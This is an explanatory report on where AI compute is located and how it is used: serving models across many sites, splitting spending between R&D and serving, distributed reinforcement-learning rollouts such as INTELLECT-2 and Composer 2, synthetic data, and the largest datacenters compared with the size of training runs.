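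Epoch AI doubts that it will happen this decade, because someone would have to gather the chips. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about a 300th of the training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2e25 FLOP, half the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, so a network with strong financial incentives could grow much larger than one that relies on volunteers. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

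Frontier companies have little reason to train this way themselves, since they can afford datacenters that use their chips more efficiently.

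## Serving a model to users from many sites

Because a model's weights don't change while it answers users' requests, its copies never have to merge their weights, as they periodically do in a DiLoCo run. Answering requests, called serving or inference, can therefore use almost every chip in a company's fleet, including chips at sites that could never join its largest training run.

### One rack, one copy

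A server first processes the whole prompt in a forward pass, then generates the answer one token at a time, with another forward pass for each token. There is no backward pass to compute gradients, so a token takes only about a third as much compute as in training, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack have 186 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 13.4 terabytes in total, so the whole model fits in one rack. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, would also fit at one byte per parameter.

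A second rack with its own copy of the model can answer about as many requests as the first, and the two don't need to communicate. A thousand racks can therefore serve about a thousand times the traffic of one, whether they are in one building or spread across a hundred towns. The company needs software that sends each request to a rack with spare capacity, and it has to send the weights to every site when it releases a new model. Sending 1 terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 minutes. Two sites training the same model synchronously would have to exchange more than 1 terabyte at every step.

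### Traffic across a site's boundary

The easiest way to compare how much data training and serving send across a site's boundary is to use a fixed amount of compute, such as 1e18 FLOP. An H100 takes about 42 minutes to do that much at the speed it reached in the Llama 3 run.

A forward pass through Llama 3 405B takes about 8.1e11 FLOP per token, so 1e18 FLOP can process 1.2 million tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, users and the site exchange 5 megabytes. If two sites had shared the training run, each would have performed about 2e19 FLOP per step while the link carried 2.4 terabytes in each direction. Each site would therefore have sent and received a total of roughly 240 gigabytes for every 1e18 FLOP it performed, almost 50,000 times as much as when serving users.

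| Use of the site (Llama 3 405B) | Data crossing the boundary per 1e18 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Serving, text alone | 5 MB |
| Serving, with fifty times as much data per token | 250 MB |
| Decoupled DiLoCo between two sites, each weight merged every 24 steps | 3.3 GB |
| Synchronous training between two sites | 240 GB |

The second row allows for formatting, encryption, images and documents, which make real traffic heavier than bare text. Mixture-of-experts models also do less arithmetic per token. With 35 billion active parameters, as in Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, the text alone would come to about 57 megabytes. Even so, serving would move far less data than synchronous training.

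Carrying the text for one H100 running at its Llama 3 training speed takes about 16 kilobits per second. A 10-gigabit-per-second line is far too slow for synchronous training, but it could carry the text for about 600,000 H100s, or 12,000 if each token took fifty times as much data.

### Limits on pooling

Long conversations use up memory. For every token in a conversation, the server keeps intermediate results that it needs to generate later tokens, called the key-value cache. Llama 3 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, which is about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. If the trillion-parameter model needed the same amount, one rack could hold this many conversations beside the weights:

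| Length of each conversation | Memory per conversation | Conversations per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 GB | 24,000 |
| 8,192 tokens | 4.2 GB | 2,900 |
| 131,072 tokens | 68 GB | 180 |
| 1 million tokens | 516 GB | 24 |

Many newer models store much less per token, but software agents also work with much longer texts than people usually type.

Chips also run a model more efficiently when they serve many conversations at once. To generate a token for one user, they have to read every active weight from memory. Because an H100's arithmetic is so much faster than its memory, it has to generate tokens for about 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, assuming one-byte weights. Mixture-of-experts models need more users, since each expert handles only some of the tokens. A rack can't serve enough users at once if it has too few customers or if very long conversations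 fill its memory. A company that spread its users over too many copies of the model would therefore waste much of its computing capacity.

The cache also makes a conversation harder to move to another site. Sending 68 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit line takes almost a minute, and recomputing the cache at the new site would occupy a whole rack for two or three seconds. So it is usually better to send the user's next message to the rack that already has the cache, even if another rack is less busy. Sacra notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges less for input it can reuse.

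Demand changes with the time of day, and most users want an answer right away, so a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Some of those chips then sit idle at night, though they can handle requests from time zones where demand is higher. Anthropic also offers a discount on requests that don't need an immediate reply, which presumably helps fill the quiet hours.

Distance to users matters little. A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km through fibre and back, which delays the start of an answer but not the stream of tokens that follows. The delay is more noticeable for an agent that calls the model a hundred times in a row, which would lose ten seconds. Customers' rules about data can restrict where a model is served more than distance does. American providers such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 from US-only servers, and spare racks in Europe can't handle those requests.

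Older chips are still useful for serving models, but how useful depends on the work. Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, an A100 is worth about a third of an H100. But it has about 60% of the H100's memory bandwidth, which often limits token generation. Processing prompts is mostly arithmetic, and the A100 does only about half as much arithmetic per watt as the H100. A company short of power rather than chips might therefore replace its A100s while they still work.

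Some models don't fit in one server or rack. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need two. The weights alone of the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 23-site design would fill more than five of the 72-chip racks. Machines that share a copy have to be close together, because they pass results to each other for every token. This rules out the smallest clusters, but each copy still needs only a few racks, and different copies don't need fast links between them.

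### Anthropic's fleet

Anthropic's fleet shows the difference well because it is spread over several suppliers and types of chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.717 million. Other companies owned almost all of these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives estimates for two large sites, and the last row of the table is the rest of the fleet.

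| Location at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier campus, Indiana | 470,000 | 39% |
| Amazon datacenter, Mississippi | about 200,000 | 17% |
| All other sites | about 520,000 | 44% |

The Indiana campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI is less sure about Mississippi, where Anthropic is probably the only user. The rest includes Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs.

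The total rests mostly on OpenAI's estimate, in a memo to investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Quartz (2026) reported in April that OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in the memo and described Anthropic as short of compute, so it had a motive to underestimate Anthropic's capacity. Spending data suggest that the estimate is instead too high. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo gives it about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for NVIDIA's. Across the full range of the estimate, the Indiana campus held between 27% and 56% of Anthropic's fleet.

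If a training run could use only that campus, about three fifths of Anthropic's chips could not be used for that run, but all of the company's chips could serve Claude.

Mixing chip types is also less of a problem for serving than for synchronous training, because each copy of the model can run on a single type. Anthropic still had to adapt its software to four types, and says the system that distributes work among them took "years of significant investment" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

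The fleet became more scattered in 2026. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Forkast lists Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, along with capacity on Microsoft's cloud and a six-year contract for 133 megawatts in Norway. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. Short-term capacity suits serving because a rented rack can start answering requests soon after it receives the weights, though Anthropic may have used part of it for research.

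A company can't always move capacity between uses, even when the hardware is suitable. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on platforms belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic paid for that compute but may not have had enough control over it to use it for research.

### Serving, experiments and final runs

Most public estimates of how companies divide their compute measure spending. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, and put its spending on research and development (R&D) that year at about $5 billion. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. Epoch AI derived its 2025 figures for Anthropic from reports in The Information. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a total of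 $8.9 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

| Company and period | R&D | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third |

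A developer can improve answers either by training a better model or by using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI calculated that a company that can trade one for the other should devote comparable amounts of compute to both. OpenAI's split in 2025 fits that calculation, but Anthropic's in 2026 does not.

Anthropic's serving costs grew more slowly than its revenue. In 2025, it had revenue of about $4.5 billion and spent about 60 cents of each dollar on serving compute. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent at most 18 cents of each dollar on serving. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI inferred the 2025 figure from Anthropic's gross margin, which normally reflects costs besides compute, but the drop is too large for those costs to explain much of it.

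R&D compute spending is much larger than spending on the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026), estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about 7% of its total compute spending. They found shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, over periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

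These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because chips are idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or prepare the next test. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 are similar. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 386,000 during 2024, and the training run would have used between 4% and 20% of the fleet's total chip time that year.

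Serving a popular model can cost far more than training it. Epoch AI estimated that the compute for serving GPT-5 to all users, including free ones, cost $4 billion while it was OpenAI's main model. The final training runs for all the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million.

If each run could use only one cluster, we would expect final runs to take a small share of compute. But a small share is weak evidence for that limit, since a company might also keep it small because experiments are a better use of its money. Cluster size probably didn't limit GPT-5's final run. Epoch AI concluded that the run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending had grown from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to spend more time and compute on training because of pressure from competitors.

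### Why experiments don't need the largest cluster

According to Denain and Wu, the rest of the R&D spending goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that a company never releases. Much of this work can be split into separate jobs. For example, an experiment may compare two ways of training a small model, and only the measurements, perhaps a few kilobytes, have to leave the cluster.

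By the rule of six, training a model with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens takes 1.1e21 FLOP. At the per-chip speed of the Llama 3 run, 64 H100s would finish in about 12 hours. Sixteen clusters of that size, each in a different city, could complete a thousand such experiments in a month, using about 3% as much chip time as Llama 3 405B. Meta's researchers tested several of their methods for very large runs on 256 GPUs or fewer.

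Larger experiments can also be spread across sites, as long as each fits on one site. Epoch AI says a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Training a separate model at each of ten sites is a good way to compare ten ideas, though a poor way to produce one large model.

Generating synthetic data is even easier to distribute, because it is the same operation as serving, with the company as the customer. (Reinforcement learning generates its rollouts in much the same way.)

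Some experiments do need the best cluster. Methods that work on small models can fail on large ones, so developers test them in what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs" before committing to the final run. The largest of these compete with the final run for the same chips. Different hardware can also spoil a comparison, so a researcher with TPUs in one place and GPUs in another should run both sides of the comparison on the same type of chip.

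### How the rest of the fleet helps training

Experiments can partly make up for a small training cluster. If they lead to a method that needs a third less compute for the same result, the final run benefits as much as it would from a cluster 1.5 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress yields a threefold gain per year, which would be equivalent to tripling the cluster every year. A company with a large fleet and a modest training cluster could therefore train a better model than a rival with a slightly larger cluster and few chips for research.

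The advantage may not last, because rivals can learn from published results or train on the leading models' answers. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open.

Serving users earns money that helps pay for research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute for all purposes, or $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, mainly because of expensive short-term capacity. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue reached $17 billion but Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss. The loss was $567 million, which was small compared with the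 $9.9 billion spent on compute, so customers were paying for most of the research as well as for their own answers.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, while its commitments for compute and leases over the following twelve months came to $69.8 billion, according to Sacra's account of the filing. Investors have to cover much of the difference, and growing revenue makes them more willing to do so. Part of the money will go to datacenters that Anthropic leases directly instead of renting compute from cloud companies. The rent for these comes to $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. Such sites take years to plan and build, so today's customers mostly help pay for training runs several models ahead.

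Smaller sites can help sooner by serving users, which leaves more of the largest site for training. If Anthropic had done all its serving on the Indiana campus in 2025, and serving took 40% of the company's total compute, the campus would have had almost no capacity left for training. Serving those users from other sites would have freed the whole campus for a single training run.

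## Reinforcement learning: a kind of training that can use scattered chips

Smaller sites can also contribute directly to a new model through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt, called a rollout, is the same operation as answering a user, so almost any site can do it. If most of the training compute goes into rollouts, most of it can come from other sites, which is a strong objection to the claim that the largest training cluster limits a model.

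### Which part of the loop needs a tight cluster

Reinforcement learning repeats four stages:

1. **Generate.** Copies of the current model attempt each task several times.
2. **Score.** A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code.
3. **Update.** The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same task. It computes a gradient that makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, then changes the weights.
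4. **Distribute.** The machines that generate rollouts receive the new weights.

Only the third stage needs a training cluster. It involves a forward and a backward pass, and the chips have to combine their gradients, as in pretraining. In the other stages, chips that work on different rollouts don't need to exchange data.

Epoch AI says that generating rollouts takes more GPU-hours than the backward pass, because memory speed often limits generation, as it does when serving users. This is true even though updating the model on the training cluster takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating. Developers also throw many rollouts away, because the model learns nothing from comparing attempts at a task that all get the same score.

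In a synchronous system, the chips that generate rollouts wait for each update. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them keep generating with slightly old weights, often two to five steps behind, while the training cluster works on earlier rollouts. The system can then send new weights while the chips keep working.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, which had trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet with DiLoCo, tried asynchronous reinforcement learning in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes two weeks of experiments on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A single trusted cluster computed all the updates. Volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own GPUs, using more than 800 machines according to Epoch AI. The tasks were 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems.

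Relay servers passed the new weights to the volunteers, who could start downloading the first pieces before the servers had received the last. Because anyone could join, Prime Intellect also had to catch cheating, such as a volunteer secretly running a smaller model. Each volunteer's machine sent a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results, which a trusted machine could check by running the finished text through the model in one forward pass. This was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. A company that uses its own sites can skip this check.

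In each round, the system collected 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. The table shows the average times for two runs, in one of which the model was asked for longer answers.

| Stage | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to all volunteers | 14 min | 14 min |
| Collecting enough checked rollouts | 22 min | 29 min |
| Total delay | 36 min | 43 min |
| Training on one round of rollouts | 22 min | 21 min |

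The delay was 1.6 to 2 times as long as a round of training, so the cluster trained on rollouts from weights two rounds old and was seldom idle. Each round included eight updates, so the rollouts were about 16 updates behind. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues had tested delays of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which learned as well as with synchronous training. That is encouraging, but the model was small and worked with texts of at most 2,048 tokens.

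The weights sent to volunteers came to 62 gigabytes, while 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each contain only about 160 megabytes of text. The average volunteer received the weights at 590 megabits per second, far less than any synchronous run of this size would need.

The volunteers supplied about 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster. If this figure counts operations performed, their chips would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every token the cluster trained on, which is hard to explain. The figure may instead refer to the chips' capacity.

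The model improved only a little. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a mathematics test (AIME 2024) and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on an instruction-following test. It also failed to learn to keep its answers to a requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the logistics work, but only weak evidence of how much a model can learn this way.

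Prime Intellect ran the successor in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200 GPUs for a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The model scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, but it started from a different base model, so the higher score isn't evidence for or against scattered chips.

The software was still asynchronous and could run across several clusters. Machines now switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout. Each generating server also now ran independently, after a standard method of coordinating them had stopped adding much speed. Output then grew in proportion to the number of servers.

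### Sending a terabyte of weights

Frontier models are much larger than INTELLECT-2. The trillion-parameter model in the serving example has 1 terabyte of weights, and sending them over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes

8e12 bits ÷ 1e11 bits per second = 80 seconds.

The transfer would take up 6% of the time between updates if they came every 22 minutes, as in INTELLECT-2, and 27% if they came every five minutes. The generating chips can keep working during the transfer, whereas sites in a synchronous pretraining run would soon have to wait.

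Developers can also send only the changes to the weights instead of a full copy. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that when weights are stored in a 16-bit format, more than 98% of them are identical from one version to the next. Reinforcement learning changes most weights so slightly that the change disappears in rounding. In the company's example, a full copy was 1,024 gibibytes (1.1 terabytes), and the compressed difference averaged 20.3 gibibytes (about 22 gigabytes).

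| Link | Full copy (1 TB) | Difference (22 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes |

Fireworks AI rents out GPUs for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports savings of up to about 100 times, and it reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained for 500 steps exactly as it would have with full copies.

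Frequent updates are harder to send without delaying training. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 GPUs in one datacenter trained a 9-billion-parameter model while eight in another generated rollouts. Each machine had a 200-gigabit connection. A training step took 68 seconds with an ordinary transfer method and 60 seconds with a better one.

*ROSE* (2026) proposes generating rollouts on GPUs that also serve users, which would use spare capacity during quiet hours. It notes that moving weights between clusters can take up to 145 seconds even over InfiniBand, a fast type of network that rarely connects separate datacenters. *AuroraRL* (2026) likewise identifies frequent weight transfers from a central cluster to distant ones as the critical problem.

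### Composer 2 on two continents

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, published the most detailed example. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. During reinforcement learning, clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts. Fireworks AI, which ran them, quotes a Cursor researcher as saying there were three, sometimes four, clusters around the world.

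After every step, the training cluster uploaded the compressed difference, a few gigabytes, to ordinary cloud storage. Each generating cluster downloaded it and reconstructed the weights, so none of them needed a direct connection to the training cluster. The programming tasks ran on a separate set of computers spread over four regions.

This arrangement also tolerates failures well. The services that generated rollouts and ran the tasks had several partial or complete outages, but the training job survived them. (Meta likewise reported higher goodput for Muse Wonder's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining.)

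Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's programming test, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model Cursor started from. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Part of the improvement over Kimi K2.5 came from further pretraining on code. Although the test is Cursor's own, Composer 2 also did well on public tests. This is much better evidence than INTELLECT-2 that scattered rollouts can help train a competitive model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published far less about where their rollouts run.

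### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

The strength of the objection depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. The largest developers don't publish that share, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

The highest reported share is Cursor's. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, used more compute for reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining its base model. Cursor itself says it increased reinforcement learning more than 20-fold for that version. A share above half is therefore possible, at least for a specialised model, but Composer 1.5 is a poor guide to the share in a general model such as Claude.

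OpenAI's models are evidence of how much reinforcement learning can achieve. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites internal figures in which GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference, but a large benefit doesn't imply a large share of the compute.

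In 2025, OpenAI may not have known how to use a much larger share. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that the company would increase its total training compute again once it learned how to scale the stages after pretraining productively.

Research on smaller models gives some idea of how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget. With small budgets, it was best to spend nearly all the compute on pretraining, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting point. As the budget for a model of a given size grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose.

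*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a less favourable result with a simplified mathematical model. Pretraining received the largest share of compute, and the share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget and then fell. Neither result establishes the right split for a frontier model, but the experiments on real language models seem the better guide.

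Reinforcement learning's share also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. In estimating training costs, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, a model that received a third of its FLOP from reinforcement learning would have spent half of its chip time on it. Chip time is the more relevant measure here because the question is how many chips can contribute.

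### What still depends on the main cluster

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and doesn't make it bigger. A developer who wants a larger base model still has to pretrain it, with all the communication that involves. The quality of the base model also affects the results of reinforcement learning. Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each with identical reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning scored higher after it.

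Cursor's plans also support this reply, because the company had shown how to use scattered clusters but still wanted a very large one for its next base model. After Composer 2, Cursor said that a lack of compute was holding it back and arranged to use xAI's Colossus sites. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company was training a much larger model from scratch there, with ten times as much total compute. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of a million H100s.

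However, pretraining doesn't always need the largest available site. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The 100,000-H100 site in the first example could perform 1e26 FLOP in about a month.

A second reply is that stale rollouts lower the quality of training. A rollout from old weights contains choices that the current model might no longer make, so it is a less accurate guide to how the current model should change. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that this does less harm than applying a late gradient, because a correct solution found by an older version of the model is still a useful example. Developers still limit the delay, and their limits vary widely.

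| Model | Age of the rollouts |
|---|---|
| Motif 3 | at most one update |
| Beam | five updates on average |
| Laguna M.1 and XS.2 | at most 10 updates |
| INTELLECT-2 | about 16 updates |

*Motif 3* (2026) describes the strictest rule, under which the software discards older rollouts and waits if it doesn't have enough fresh ones. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the boundary between speed and stability at about 10 updates, based on earlier experiments. According to *WeightBridge* (2026), models differ in how sensitive they are to stale rollouts, and the methods that correct for staleness need extra computation and tuning. A delay that is safe for one model may therefore be too long for another.

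Most of the delay doesn't come from distance, though. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes the problem to long tasks. Some rollouts last far longer than others, and the weights change several times before the long ones finish, which would happen even in a single building. If a company updates the weights every five minutes and needs 80 seconds to send them, distance adds about a quarter of an update to the rollouts' age. Switching to new weights in the middle of a rollout, as Composer 2 and INTELLECT-3 did, means that at least the later tokens come from newer weights. Staleness is therefore only a weak reason to keep all the chips on one site, though it does justify limiting asynchronous training.

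The third reply is that one cluster still has to compute the updates. Its size limits how many rollouts the model can learn from, and therefore how many other chips are useful. Suppose the company with ten equal sites used one for updates and, as in INTELLECT-2, needed 4.5 times as much compute for rollouts. It could use five and a half sites for the run, and the other four and a half would not help. The run could be 5.5 times as large as the training cluster, but no larger.

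That multiple applies only to reinforcement learning. If the company spent 50 days on pretraining at one site and 50 days on reinforcement learning at five and a half sites, it would use on average 3.25 times as many chips as a single site has.

The multiple may grow as models improve, because developers need harder tasks, at which few attempts succeed, and so have to generate more rollouts for each useful one. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to rise for this reason. They also suggest, but did not test, training separate models on different kinds of tasks and merging them, perhaps with DiLoCo, which would spread the updates across scattered chips as well. The training cluster was not the bottleneck for Composer 2, so Cursor could use slower, more precise arithmetic for the backward pass.

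### Synthetic training data

A developer can also have one model write training text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and train another model on it. Scattered chips are even better suited to this than to rollouts, because the model that writes the text doesn't change. Each site has to download that model's weights only once, and a week's delay in delivering the text hardly matters. A trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in less than an hour.

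Prime Intellect has done this with volunteers. Its SYNTHETIC-1 project collected two million worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, SYNTHETIC-2 used pipeline parallelism to split the model that generated the data across machines.

Generating the text can take a lot of compute. If the two models are the same size and the second trains on every token once, generation takes a third as much arithmetic as training. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, generation takes more than three times as much arithmetic as training.

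Staleness isn't a concern with synthetic data, but the other two replies still apply. The model that writes the text needed a training cluster for its own pretraining, and learning from the text is ordinary training. More synthetic data can make a run more productive, but it doesn't let more chips take part in it. Denain and Wu don't count generating the data as part of the final run, so a company could use several sites for it without increasing the run's recorded size.

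## Does the largest site predict the largest run? The record since 2023

If the largest training cluster limits the size of a run, the largest site should predict the largest run reasonably well. That would be useful, because a big datacenter is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that a datacenter's cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, whereas companies seldom publish how much compute a run used.

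### The record-holders

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of most sites in H100-equivalents from their power supply and chip efficiency. The table lists the largest site at each date since August 2024. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and its latest ranking. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. New Carlisle is the Project Rainier campus in Indiana.

| From | Site | H100-equivalents | Owner | Users |
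|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | 80,000 | Google | Google |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | xAI | xAI |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | xAI | xAI |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta | Meta |
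| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |

Epoch AI expects that, 80% of the time, its capacity estimates for record-holding sites are within a factor of 1.3 of the true value and its dates are within three months. So the September date for Colossus 1 is compatible with the July date given earlier.

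A doubling every seven months is growth of 3.3 times a year. When Epoch AI added random errors to its data in 1,000 simulations, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI made this calculation in June 2026, before Colossus 2 took the record, but the trend has held. Growth from 100,000 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in November 2026 is also 3.3 times a year. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

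The next table shows the five largest sites in late November 2026, as ranked by Epoch AI. The last column assumes a 100-day run at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, as in the first example, where 100,000 H100s performed 3.5e26 FLOP.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 5.1e27 |
| Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 3.5e27 |
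| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 2.8e27 |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 MW | 2.7e27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | 2.7e27 |

Colossus 2 and Abilene each have at least as much computing capacity as all ten sites in that example combined. The ranking of the largest sites depends on the measure and on who compiles it. New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch AI expected it to be the first site to reach a gigawatt.

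### What the largest site could have done

Run sizes are much less certain. The estimates in the next table come from Epoch AI, as reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, except for the Claude figure. That figure is the limit Anthropic's chief science officer gave for most of the year's models. For each model, the table uses the largest site three months before release, when training was probably under way.

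| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Site's FLOP in 100 days | Run as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.2e26 | 100,000 | 3.5e26 | 92% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4.0e26 | 100,000 | 3.5e26 | 115% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 5.0e25 | 100,000 | 3.5e26 | 15% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 200,000 | 6.9e26 | 73% |
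| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.3e25 | 200,000 | 6.9e26 | 9% |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | under 1e26 | 300,000 or more | 1.0e27 or more | under 10% |

The site capacities seem about right. Lee's estimate of about 70 GPT-4-sized runs at Fairwater Atlanta comes to roughly 1.5e27 FLOP, and this method gives 1.3e27. Training in an 8-bit format would roughly double each site's capacity and halve the shares.

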